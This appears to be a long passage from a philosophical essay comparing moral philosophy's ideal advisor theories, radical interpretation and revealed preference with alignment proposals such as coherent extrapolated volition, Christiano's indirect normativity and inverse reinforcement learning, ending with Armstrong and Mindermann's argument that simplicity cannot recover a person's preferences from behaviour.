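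There were 18 possible sets of scores. That is the number one gets if the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and if accepting it would do no harm, some harm or great harm, and would deprive the patient of no benefit, some or a lot. The Andersons gave the computer the correct answers for four of the 18, and it produced a principle that also gave the correct answers for the other 14. The principle was that the doctor should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. If the 18 cases do break down this way, she should challenge the refusal in seven and accept it in eleven, including all nine in which the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

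The Andersons believed that nobody had stated this principle before, though they thought it was implicit in what ethicists already agreed on. Claims to be first are hard to check, and a person could have found the principle by working through 18 cases by hand. More importantly, Ross's answer failed a condition that the Andersons imposed, and the answer that met it had new content. That is good evidence for premise 4, but machine ethics deserves the credit for the new question.

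Machine ethicists had a model to work from. The Andersons took their method from John Rawls's 1951 article "Outline for a Decision Procedure for Ethics", which proposed generalizing from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases and revising it. At least one prominent moral philosopher had therefore already worked on a procedure for ethics.

The program's precision also begins only after someone has decided that a refusal is less than fully autonomous or that the harm would be great, and has typed in the numbers. A chess program, by contrast, can read everything it needs from the board. The Andersons' principle is an effective procedure for a machine that already has the scores, but most of the difficulty in a patient's case is in assigning them.

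### What no computer could work out

Eighteen cases are few enough to list, but moral choices can quickly become too numerous to list. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) introduces the problem with a salad bar. Pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes may each be delicious but disgusting together, so someone who wants the best salad may have to consider every combination instead of judging each ingredient once. With *n* ingredients there are 2*ⁿ* − 1 combinations, so each added ingredient roughly doubles the number. Thirty ingredients give more than a billion combinations, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one a second.

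Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Checking every combination in the salad problem takes a number of steps that grows exponentially, and most experts believe no method avoids such growth. Moral planning can have the same structure, because two acts that each do good may do harm together.

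Stenseke examined the main families of moral theory and found problems of this kind in each. Consequentialists must search through combinations of actions and infer causes from uncertain evidence. People who follow rules must work out what a general rule implies in a new situation and how others will respond. Virtue ethicists, who ask what a person of good character would do, rely on learning from experience, which may need an unmanageable number of examples. He concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible."

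Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve them in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop is one such problem. A criterion can therefore be precise without being effective. The rule "Never start a program that will run forever" is precise, for example, but no machine could always tell whether it was complying. *How to build nice robots* (Stenseke, 2025) points out that machines reasoning in formal logic run into limits of this sort.

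Bales could accept all of this, since the best plan is still the best even if no machine can find it. The results also concern exact answers and the hardest cases, and a machine may do well enough on ordinary cases with an approximate method. But the results count against the hope that choosing the right moral theory will make the computing easy. In Stenseke's view, even following rules is simple only after someone has done the hard work of justifying them and deciding when they apply.

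The need for tractability is also unlikely to be unique to machines. Stenseke proposes that the same limits constrain human moral thinking, since people show no sign of being able to solve problems that are intractable for computers. Philosophers already knew about these limits in a rough form. In the 1950s and 1960s, the critics whom Bales answered were complaining that nobody has time to compare all the consequences of everything they might do, and complexity theory made that complaint exact. But these critics had not asked utilitarians for a definition of the good that a program could evaluate.

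### Vague subjects

We may be wrong to want such a definition. Aristotle warned at the start of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we should look for only as much precision as the subject allows. If someone defined middle age as beginning at 45 years and 12 days, we would suspect the definition because it is so exact. Goodness may be inexact in the same way, with no fact about how much beauty is worth a given amount of solidarity. If so, Railton was right to leave out the weights, and a program that contains them is wrong about value.

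A defender of the chess argument can admit this and still need the program. The cellist will either practise on Sunday or visit her neighbour, even if neither is better. A machine that chooses for her must also pick one, and what it does in a borderline case follows from something in its code. The programmer could have it toss a coin or ask the cellist, but either way the programmer needs a test for which cases are borderline, and that test will set a sharp boundary where goodness may not have one.

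The objection succeeds against anyone who offers a computable formula as the truth about what is good, but it is much weaker against someone who offers the formula as a workable guide for a machine. Muehlhauser and his co-author took the second position about CEV, which they described as a way for an AI to learn what is valuable with reasonable accuracy, not as a definition of value. Like the delivery driver who settles for a decent route, a programmer who takes this position is looking for a good enough approximation, which is not quite what the philosopher is asking for.

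### Instructions in plain English

When Yudkowsky wrote his comment, it was natural to suppose that programmers would have to write a machine's goal by hand. Today the couple with the wedding could type "seat our guests so that everyone has a good time", with a few notes about each guest, into a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text. They would get back a seating plan, quite possibly a sensible one, although nobody had defined a good time. Anthropic shapes the behaviour of its language model Claude with a document in ordinary English, which it calls a constitution. If prose can guide a machine, the philosophy student's advice was not so useless, and the demand for an effective specification may have applied only to one style of engineering.

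The evidence that language models can handle moral language is fairly strong. Stenseke cites studies in which models reproduced human moral judgements almost perfectly and gave more trustworthy and thoughtful moral advice than expert ethicists did. So a programmer who wants a machine to recognize cruelty no longer has to define cruelty first.

But training still involves a computable test. In a common training method, people rank a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The reward model is an effective specification, since a computer evaluates it millions of times, but nobody wrote it down, and nobody can read it to check whether it matches what they meant by "helpful" or "kind". Similarly, DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in 2017 without any human account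 of good moves, but it still needed the rules that determine who has won, because it learned from the results of its games. In ethics, human rankings have to replace those rules, and Stenseke asks whose values the rankers represent.

The plain-English objection therefore defeats the claim that philosophers must state their criterion in computable form before anyone can build a machine that acts on it. The division of labour is then rather like the one Bales described. The machine runs a procedure that training produced, and people judge the procedure by a criterion that they can state only in words. A vague criterion can serve that purpose as long as people can tell when the machine departs from it. This can be difficult even when the text is clear, because a model's behaviour doesn't depend on the text alone. One study that Stenseke cites found that language models tailored their moral judgements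 to the user's political identity.

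## Idealized preference: from ideal advisors to extrapolated volition

One criterion for judging a machine is what a person would want if they were better informed. Moral philosophers have argued about this idea for some 150 years. It is the closest their work comes to what alignment writers later proposed, so the charge of reinvention should be easiest to prove here.

### Advice from a better-informed self

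What is good for someone is presumably related to what they want, but it can't be just whatever they want, because people sometimes want things by mistake. In an example that the philosopher Bernard Williams published in 1981, a man who wants a gin and tonic is about to mix his tonic with petrol, which he thinks is gin. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, used a thirsty person who mistakes a glass of poison for water. Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson, writing on LessWrong, used a glass of bleach. In each case, the drinker would stop wanting the drink if they knew what was in the glass.

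Henry Sidgwick considered a remedy in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). On this view, a man's future good is what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately pictured the consequences of everything he could do. John Rawls wrote in 1971 that a person's good is the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry out the plan.

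In 1979, Richard Brandt described something closer to a procedure, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant information to mind at suitable moments, and the desires that survive are the rational ones. The economist John Harsanyi gave a similar account of true preferences in 1982, so the idea was not confined to ethics.

Muehlhauser and Williamson point out a gap in these accounts. Someone who wants to see a film has a reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them already knows and has no wish to look it up. Peter Railton avoided this problem by asking what the informed person would want the ordinary one to want. In *Facts and Values* (1986), he identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue," if he looked at his actual position with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and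 the world around him, made no mistakes in reasoning and always chose suitable means to his ends. Shemmer still quotes this definition in full in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (2011).

David Lewis's 1989 version concerns what is valuable in general. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. In his account, valuing something means wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking.

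According to ideal advisor theories, such as Railton's, what is good for a person is what a fully informed, rational version of that person would want for them. The name comes from Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), which argues against these theories.

### The glass of bleach

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) starts with a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in that sense his volition. In his 2013 comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post, he described the idea as a procedure that a machine could follow. It would apply, for example, to a thirsty woman who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water.

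1. The AI observes her and builds a model that predicts her decisions. The model correctly predicts that she will drink the bleach.
2. It separates what she values, such as quenching her thirst and staying alive, from what she believes, such as that the glass contains water.
3. It replaces her beliefs with its own, which are more accurate.
4. It runs the altered model again. This time the model leaves the glass alone and asks for water, so the AI brings her water.

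CEV extends this by giving the people in the model more time to think as well as more knowledge, and by letting them change in the ways they would like to change. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow the hatred. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. The model also lets people influence one another as they would in real life, since few people form their values alone.

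The AI then acts where the extrapolated wishes of humankind agree. This is not a majority vote, because a strong and settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky named three things that should make the machine more cautious:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred might equally well end up wanting a banana or not, the machine shouldn't assume either.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't.
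- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

Distance and spread weaken a "yes" to an outcome faster than they weaken a "no". For example, if our remote future selves would love cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with it, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish extrapolating a person from idealizing one. Idealizing a pianist means describing a version of her with certain perfections, such as never playing a wrong note. Extrapolating her means asking what she would be like after some change, such as ten more years of practice. She might play better, or she might have injured her wrists and come to hate the piano. An extrapolated person develops from the real one and is not guaranteed to be ideal.

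The second step of the procedure also assumes that a person's values are consistent enough to extract. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained alignment ideas, describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to rate onions both higher and lower than mushrooms. One could still help this person by offering all three toppings, by measuring which one gives the most pleasure, or by explaining the circle and asking again. These methods may lead to different pizzas, so whoever builds the machine has to choose a method.

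### Sobel and Rosati

Ten years before Yudkowsky's essay, Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the whole approach was unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson count four objections in his paper.

The first is that there are too many voices. A woman's outlook changes over her life, so her fully informed self at twenty may give different advice from her fully informed self at sixty. Choosing one of them looks arbitrary, and combining their advice requires a way to weigh one against the other.

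The next two objections concern how an advisor could become fully informed. Sobel holds that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil a person for judging another. Someone who has run a nightclub for thirty years can't find out what a monastery is like for a man who has never left it. Sobel therefore imagines an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. His second objection is that suddenly remembering a monk's life along with a thousand others is nothing like living it, so the advisor may misjudge it. His third is that the process might drive the advisor mad.

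The fourth objection is that an advisor who has known perfection may find ordinary life so wretched by comparison that they recommend death. Someone who suffers brain damage may likewise judge their new life harshly because they measure it against the old one.

Rosati also objected, as Norlin (1995) reports in a review, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and an advisor's wishes may not. For example, the advisor needs empathy to understand how it feels to have a friend who constantly points out one's faults. If the person being advised has no empathy, the wishes of an empathetic advisor may not matter to them. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate wants it. Murphy (1999) notes a similar complaint against Rawls, that the choices of imaginary people don't bind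 real ones. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* (Beaulieu 1997) replies to Rosati by treating a person's ideals as part of what already motivates them.

Rosati's other objection is that the fully informed advisor may be impossible. We imagine a "birds-eye point of view" from which one person could take in all the lives they might lead. But fully appreciating a life of sympathy for others requires a different character from fully appreciating a life of cheerful insensitivity. An advisor who could take on both characters would have no character of their own on which to base a preference for either life. Norlin doubts that this proves the advisor impossible, and adds that the argument affects only theories that require complete information. A theory based on what a person would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing might escape it. Brandt's account is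 of this kind, since it was limited to available information.

### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson think CEV can escape the first three of Sobel's objections. They adapt Bostrom's 2009 proposal for people unsure which moral theory is true, in which each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament. In their version, the AI simulates many copies of one person, starting at different ages and developing in different directions, and some of the copies vote and trade over what the person should do. The voting and trading provide a way to combine the voices. Nobody has to live more than one life, so nobody needs amnesia or goes mad from recovering a thousand sets of memories.

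They admit that the fourth objection may still hold, because a parliament of flourishing selves could look down on the original. Yudkowsky replied that the problem probably wouldn't arise. People feel a loss about two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, which explains why an advisor used to perfection would recoil from ordinary life. But these feelings depend on where a person starts and can lead to circular preferences, like the ones about pizza. Any procedure that produces a consistent utility function has to convert the feelings into judgements about outcomes, and an advisor who judges outcomes has no reason to see the original person's life as a loss. This is a good reply, but it works only if the builder converts the feelings in that way.

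The parliament also needs rules for bargaining, and apparently harmless rules can be disastrous. In a note that he added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in Bostrom's. Under those rules, members who fail to agree fall back on a lottery in which each has an equal chance of becoming dictator. Suppose that 1 member in 100 wants to create a hell for everybody else. Give heaven a value of 1, nothing at all a value of 0, and hell a value of −100. For each of the other 99 members, the lottery is worth

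0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

They would do better to give the hundredth member everything in return for a promise not to build hell, since that deal is worth 0. The calculation is about a society, but a single person's possible selves could be just as hostile to one another. Muehlhauser and Williamson add that if most of a person's possible lives would drive that person insane, a parliament of randomly chosen members would be mostly insane.

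In the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, Gwern, who researched Sobel's paper at Muehlhauser's request, traces the problem to Sobel's requirement that the advisor never err. Gwern thinks that no agent could meet this requirement under any moral theory, and that without it we can tolerate advisors who are sometimes muddled or ignorant.

### What a method has to find

Muehlhauser and Williamson's defence of CEV depends on treating it only as a way of finding out what a person values. Such a method can be useful even if it sometimes fails, whereas one clear counterexample refutes an ideal advisor theory, because that theory defines a person's good.

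People can use a method without a theory of what it measures, but its results can be right or wrong only if there is a fact independent of them. The philosopher David Enoch made a related point in 2005, in a passage quoted in a comment under Gwern's post. People replace a watch's weak battery because the watch may otherwise drift from the real time. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery wouldn't make the watch more accurate. Similarly, improving a person's knowledge before asking what they want makes sense if their answer is supposed to track something independent of that answer.

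Enoch aimed this at philosophers who say that the ideal person's wishes make things good. Muehlhauser and Williamson can agree with him, since on their view CEV is like the watch and only indicates what is good. But then they have to explain what it is indicating. If a person's good is independent of the extrapolation, someone has to say what that good is, or at least how to recognize it, which is what moral philosophers were trying to do. If a person's good is just whatever the extrapolation produces, then CEV is a definition after all, and Sobel's objections apply in full.

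Yudkowsky leans towards the second answer. Arbital pairs CEV with a theory on which asking what is right amounts to asking what an idealized version of oneself would want. In the 2004 essay he proposes to take the reply he would give if he knew more and had grown up further, "and call it the right answer." But he also warns there that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would not have to change his opinions if he disagreed with it.

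A third possibility is to let people as they are now judge the result. Muehlhauser and Williamson hint at this when they say they would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew what their parliaments had decided. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before anyone started the machine. But he recognized that someone from the America of 1800 would find much of the America of 2000 appalling, including things we regard as progress. If the judge says no, the procedure may have failed, or it may have discovered something the judge cannot yet accept.

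The defence therefore does part of what Muehlhauser and Williamson want. It answers complaints that CEV is sometimes imprecise, or that some pairs of lives can't be ranked, because any method has such limits. But it doesn't answer the complaint that the advice may be systematically wrong, as in Sobel's fourth objection, because nobody can measure a method's errors without some idea of the correct answer. Yudkowsky joked that one could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode its waving leaves, and call the result Fred's volition.

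### Settings that someone must choose

Even people who agree on the standard have to tell the machine how to run the procedure. Suppose a woman who eats meat will watch a film about slaughterhouses and read a farmer's defence of his work. If she sees the film first, she may be too angry to take the farmer seriously. If she reads the defence first, she may see the film as a record of bad farms and go on eating meat from good ones. She gets the same information either way, but may end up with different wishes. If *s* is her starting state, and *F* and *D* are the changes made by the film and the defence, then *D*(*F*(*s*)), in which the film comes first, need not equal *F*(*D*(*s*)).

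The starting state *s* matters too. The woman is different at seventeen than at forty, and may be different again in the week after a funeral. The procedure must also stop somewhere. Yudkowsky mentions letting a person think for a year and letting them grow up for fifty years, and these could give opposite answers.

Philosophers had already noticed much of this. Sobel's first objection is about starting states, and the amnesia model exists because the order of experiences matters. Rawls said we should stop deliberating when further thought is no longer worth the time it takes. That rule is sensible for a person with a job and a family, but a simulated person with unlimited time gives up nothing by deliberating further, so under the rule they would never stop.

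Sobel took the different answers produced by different orders as a reason to reject the theory. A philosopher who kept the theory could say there is sometimes no fact about which life is better for a person. But a program has to present either the film or the farmer first. Railton's definition doesn't specify the order, so a program could not evaluate it even with unlimited computing power. Any version a program could evaluate would contain decisions about whose wishes count and after how much thought, and those decisions affect what is good for the woman. They resemble the executor's decision about the painting more than her valuation of the furniture. CEV passes the test for a descendant question because an answer that would have satisfied Railton fails the new condition, and the answers that meet it have extra content.

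A cautious builder can make the decisions less arbitrary by having the machine try many orders of the facts and act only where nearly all of them lead to the same wish. Yudkowsky's spread serves roughly this purpose. For example, no sensible order leads the thirsty woman to want the bleach. But someone still has to decide which orders to try, how likely each one is and how much agreement is enough.

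Yudkowsky also suggested letting the extrapolated people choose the settings themselves. His definition includes the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", and he hoped the first version would be good enough to design a better one. He acknowledged that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", because programmers must choose the settings for the first version. Different first versions might all lead to the same final version, or they might lead to several, each of which approves of itself. He was prepared to accept the second outcome as long as people liked the result.

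### A vote among ideal selves

Philosophers have since run into the problem of settings even though they had no machine to build. A 2022 article in *Synthese* argued that idealizing a person usually produces many ideal selves, with no fact about which of them has authority. Its example is Greenie, who cares deeply about the environment. With full information and perfect reasoning, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an eco-terrorist, and each of these selves would have a consistent outlook.

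The article considers a vote. In a Borda count over three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the third gets 0. Suppose Greenie has five ideal selves who vote like this:

| Ideal selves | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Terrorist | Biologist | Conservationist |
| Two | Conservationist | Biologist | Terrorist |
| One | Biologist | Conservationist | Terrorist |

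Biology, the moderate option, wins with 6 points to conservation's 5 and terrorism's 4, although only one self ranked it first. This is very close to the parliament that Muehlhauser and Williamson proposed nine years earlier.

The article rejects the vote because real people could never work out how all their ideal selves would vote, and might not be motivated by the result if someone told them. The author thinks that reasons should be within people's reach and able to motivate them. An engineer need not agree, and a machine that counts the votes removes the first difficulty, though perhaps not the second. The article prefers to let the actual, flawed Greenie choose which ideal self to trust. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay on the same family of views, likewise concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell people what to value unless people let them.

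This solution resembles Yudkowsky's Last Judge, since an ordinary person has the final say. But Greenie would have to survey every self she might become, which the author admits is impossible. The article treats this as an account of what makes her reasons what they are, with everyday habits such as choosing a role model as a rough approximation. Academic philosophers were therefore asking how to get from many ideal selves to one answer, and even borrowed voting rules to do it, but they did not have to supply a procedure that would finish.

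### People inside the calculation

A machine that simulates Greenie's ideal selves to find out what they would want might bring them into existence, which a philosopher asking the same question doesn't do. If the simulation is detailed enough, the simulated people could be conscious. The machine would then be creating people, putting them through decades of doubt and grief to see what they conclude, and switching them off. If one of them went mad, as Sobel's advisor does, the madness would harm someone as well as pose a difficulty for the theory.

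Yudkowsky discussed this in 2004, pointing out that we can often guess what a friend would say without creating a second friend in our heads, so a machine might predict people from cruder models. It might also predict a population better than it could predict any one member. For example, it could predict with 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree to something, without being able to predict which ones. But he worried that a ban on conscious simulations could bias the results, especially on moral questions such as which simulations count as conscious, and he said he had no solution yet.

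Ethicists have long asked whether people may harm someone to learn something useful, and medical researchers work under rules about it. They have also long asked whether people may create a person for a purpose. In the literature on ideal advisors, though, I have not found the question of whether consulting the advisor would wrong the advisor. Nobody had to ask it there, because consulting was only a figure of speech, but it arises once someone intends to run the procedure.

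### Christiano's room

Paul Christiano, then studying theoretical computer science, published *A formalization of indirect normativity* on his blog in 2012. Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for telling a machine how to find out what to value instead of giving it a list of values. Christiano proposed defining the result of someone's reflection mathematically, without having to calculate it.

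He needs a description of a particular person, but nobody can yet copy a brain into a computer. Researchers would instead collect an enormous record, *D*, of what the person saw and heard and how they and their brain responded. Let *M* be the simplest program that reproduces *D*. If *D* is large enough, *M* may work as the person's brain does, because a program that merely memorized so many responses would be longer.

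Next comes an imaginary room, *E*, which contains a terminal connected to a computer with unlimited memory and speed. A programmer can write *E* down exactly. The simulated person *M* sits in the room and thinks for as long as they like. They can use the computer to check arguments, run copies of themselves as colleagues, or design a better way of reflecting. In the end they type out a utility function. Call it *U*:

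*U* = what *M* finally types after interacting with *E*.

The AI's goal is to maximize *U*. It can't calculate *U* exactly, just as a chess program can't calculate the exact value of the opening position, but it can reason about *U*. For example, when deciding whether to let the real person drink bleach, it can conclude that someone with endless time to think would almost certainly have typed a function that scores accidental poisoning very low. The AI doesn't need to simulate anyone to conclude this, although harder questions might give it a reason to.

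The definition lets *M* choose most of the settings, including which facts to look up, in what order, and when to stop. That is more specific than Railton's definition, and it partly answers Rosati's worry about authority, because the person who reflects starts with the original's concerns and chooses each change. The definition doesn't guarantee that *M* stays sane after a thousand years at a terminal, or that *M* ever types anything.

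Someone still has to choose the person and the measure of simplicity. A different *M* would presumably type a different *U*, and combining people brings back the problems of the parliament. If simplicity means program length, it depends on the programming language, and no program can find the shortest match in every case, because it can't always tell which candidates will ever finish. A limit on running time would fix this, but someone would have to choose the limit. *D* also covers only situations in which researchers recorded the person. Two programs can agree on every recorded response but respond differently after a century in the room, where there are no recordings to show which of them is still the person.

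## Learnability: whether behaviour reveals what a person values

Yudkowsky's procedure for the thirsty woman depends on separating what she values from what she believes, but the machine only observes her reaching for the glass of bleach. She would do this whether she thought it was water and wanted to live or knew it was bleach and wanted to die. Learnability depends on whether the machine could collect any evidence that distinguishes these two cases.

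Ideal advisor theories define a person's good without an account of how an outsider could find out what that person wants now, and they don't need one. But philosophers of mind, philosophers of language and economists did ask how behaviour is connected to desire.

### Interpreting Karl

David Lewis came closest to the alignment question in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), where he imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and how he would behave in other circumstances. The interpreter initially knows nothing about what Karl believes, wants or means, and has to work it out from these facts.

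Lewis gave this interpreter unlimited memory and intelligence because he was asking what makes it true that Karl wants a sandwich, not how anyone could discover it. He called the limits on a real investigator's evidence and time irrelevant to his topic.

Physics doesn't mention desires, so the interpreter needs principles that connect the two. Lewis proposed six, of which two matter most here:

- *Rationalization.* The beliefs and desires that the interpreter ascribes to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl's arm goes up, they should make raising it the best thing he could do.
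- *Charity.* The interpreter should represent Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire, with allowances for the life he has led. Karl may like raw eel if his upbringing taught him to.

Lewis's principle of charity draws on Donald Davidson, who argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and what he believes at the same time. Suppose a visitor points at a lemon and says a word you don't know. You can take the word to mean "lemon" only if you assume that he recognizes lemons. If he thinks it is a lime, the word may mean "lime". Davidson's solution, which Lewis quotes, is to look for a theory that makes the speaker "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". The interpreter has to judge what is true and good. Lewis anticipated the complaint that this judgment is only our opinion,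 and replied by asking whether we should use an opinion we don't hold.

Lewis was also confident that the principles, once complete, would not allow two perfect but conflicting interpretations of Karl. He wrote that a proof that the known principles did allow this would show only that some principle was still missing. Edward Elliott records in *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) that by 1986 Lewis expected that matching Karl's behaviour would leave his beliefs and desires underdetermined "very badly". Lewis therefore relied on further presumptions about what a person can want. For example, we can't make sense of someone who simply craves a saucer of mud, so if Karl eats mud we should look for another explanation, such as a belief that it will cure him.

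The problem would remain even if Karl were rational. A woman who carries an umbrella may think rain is likely and mind it a little, or think it is unlikely and mind it a lot. A 50% chance of losing 4 and a 10% chance of losing 20 both give an expected loss of 2. One could offer her bets on the weather to find out which is true. But Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson point out in *Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021) that, in the version of decision theory Lewis and Davidson used, even a perfectly rational person's complete choices often leave open which of two things she thinks more likely. They add that Leonard Savage's rival theory settles this but requires preferences about impossible acts, such as one that has the same result whether or not a meteorite kills everybody.

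### The last apple

Some economists tried to define preferences without referring to the mind at all. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that in the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938, a preference is just a formal record of choice. Saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means only that they take tea when they could have had coffee. The theory requires only that their choices be consistent.

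The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that choices alone don't show whether someone is consistent. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he gave the example of a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. She seems inconsistent, because the extra apple reverses her choice between having an apple and having nothing. An observer has to know about her manners to see that her choices are consistent.

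A defender of the standard theory can say that taking the last apple and taking one of two are different options, so she never reversed a preference. This works only because the defender already knows why she left the apple. If economists could split options whenever it was convenient, any behaviour would count as consistent. *Revealed Preference and External Reference* (Dowding 2002) defends rational choice theory against Sen, but agrees that one must look beyond the choices to the chooser's motives.

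### Reinforcement learning in reverse

AI researchers ran into this problem when they tried to teach machines by example. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores each step of behaviour. It is hard to write one for good driving, but easy to record good drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore infers, from the recorded behaviour, a reward function that would explain it.

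In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed person behaves optimally and found that many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. The most trivial, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, gives every action a reward of zero. Under that function any behaviour is optimal, including driving into a wall. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function on which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero function but doesn't guarantee that the chosen function matches what the person values.

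New circumstances can remove much of this ambiguity. The house guest who can't tell whether her host likes his coffee black could put milk in the fridge and see what he does. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved a mathematical version of this for people who choose with a certain kind of randomness. If a learner sees someone pursue the same rewards in environments that differ enough, it can recover those rewards up to a constant, which doesn't affect what the person should do.

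The milk test still assumes that the host chooses what he likes. If he is half asleep and never opens the fridge, he will go on drinking black coffee that he doesn't enjoy. Researchers often allow for mistakes by assuming that people are noisily rational, so that they usually pick the better option and sometimes slip. In the commonest model, the probability of choosing option *c* is proportional to

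exp(*β* × *U*(*c*)),

where *U*(*c*) is how much the person values *c* and *β* is how reliably they act on their values. If someone gives chocolate a value of 1 and vanilla 0, and *β* is 2, they choose chocolate about 88% of the time.

This model works for a person whose slips are random. It fails for a smoker who wants to quit but lights up every evening after dinner, because a slip that happens every night looks like a strong preference. Psychologists have found many such regular errors. The formula also depends only on the product of *β* and *U*. Suppose *β* is −2, which means the person tends to pick what they value less, and chocolate has a value of −1. They again choose chocolate 88% of the time.

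### The man who always picks chocolate

Nobody expects to meet a person with a negative *β*. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what entitles a machine to rule such people out. They describe a person with a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, forgetfulness and bias. If *π* is what the person would do in every situation, then

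*π* = *p*(*R*).

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that a machine knows a person's behaviour, *π*, perfectly and has to infer the reward function, *R*. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first, because for any reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour.

Consider a man who always picks chocolate over vanilla. Three explanations fit him perfectly:

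| Explanation | Reward for chocolate | Reward for vanilla | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| He loves chocolate and is rational | 1 | 0 | Pick the higher reward |
| He hates chocolate and is perfectly anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Pick the lower reward |
| He is indifferent and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Pick chocolate, whatever the rewards |

Suppose a man chooses chocolate over vanilla. He may prefer chocolate and choose accordingly, prefer vanilla and always act against his own preferences, or have no preference. A machine built to give him what he wants should serve chocolate in the first case and vanilla in the second, while in the third it makes no difference. Watching him in new situations doesn't help, because one can extend all three explanations to cover whatever he does next. If he says that he loves chocolate, then under the second explanation this is another self-defeating act.

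The machine has no safe option either. Suppose one flavour is worth 1 to him and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which is which. If it serves the wrong one, he is 2 worse off than with the right one. If it tosses a coin, his expected loss is 1, and no other method guarantees a smaller expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that when any reward function is possible, whatever a machine does risks losing at least half as much as the worst behaviour could.

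### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the explanation on which a man hates chocolate and always acts against his own preferences is no more complex than the one on which he likes chocolate, although it looks more contrived. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

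1. Any explanation that fits the man reproduces everything he would do, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for *π*.
2. Each explanation in the table needs only a few more lines than *π*. For the rational one, the program gives a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. All three are therefore about as short as possible.
3. The explanation we would accept has to add something to *π*. It has to specify which of his actions were mistakes, and how bad they were.

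Suppose *π* takes 1,000,000 bits to describe, a table-style explanation takes 100 more, and the sensible one takes 10,000 more. Under a standard rule for preferring simplicity, each extra bit halves an explanation's initial plausibility, so the sensible explanation is initially 2⁹⁹⁰⁰ times less plausible than the table-style one. Observing his behaviour can't change that ratio, because both explanations predict it perfectly.

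Even if someone found the sensible explanation, another would fit the behaviour equally well. Reversing every reward and making the planner do the opposite of what it did before leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. If the sensible explanation is that the man wants to live but sometimes forgets his seat belt, the reversed one is that he wants to die and almost always fails. The reversal adds only a couple of minus signs to the program, so simplicity can't distinguish between the two explanations.

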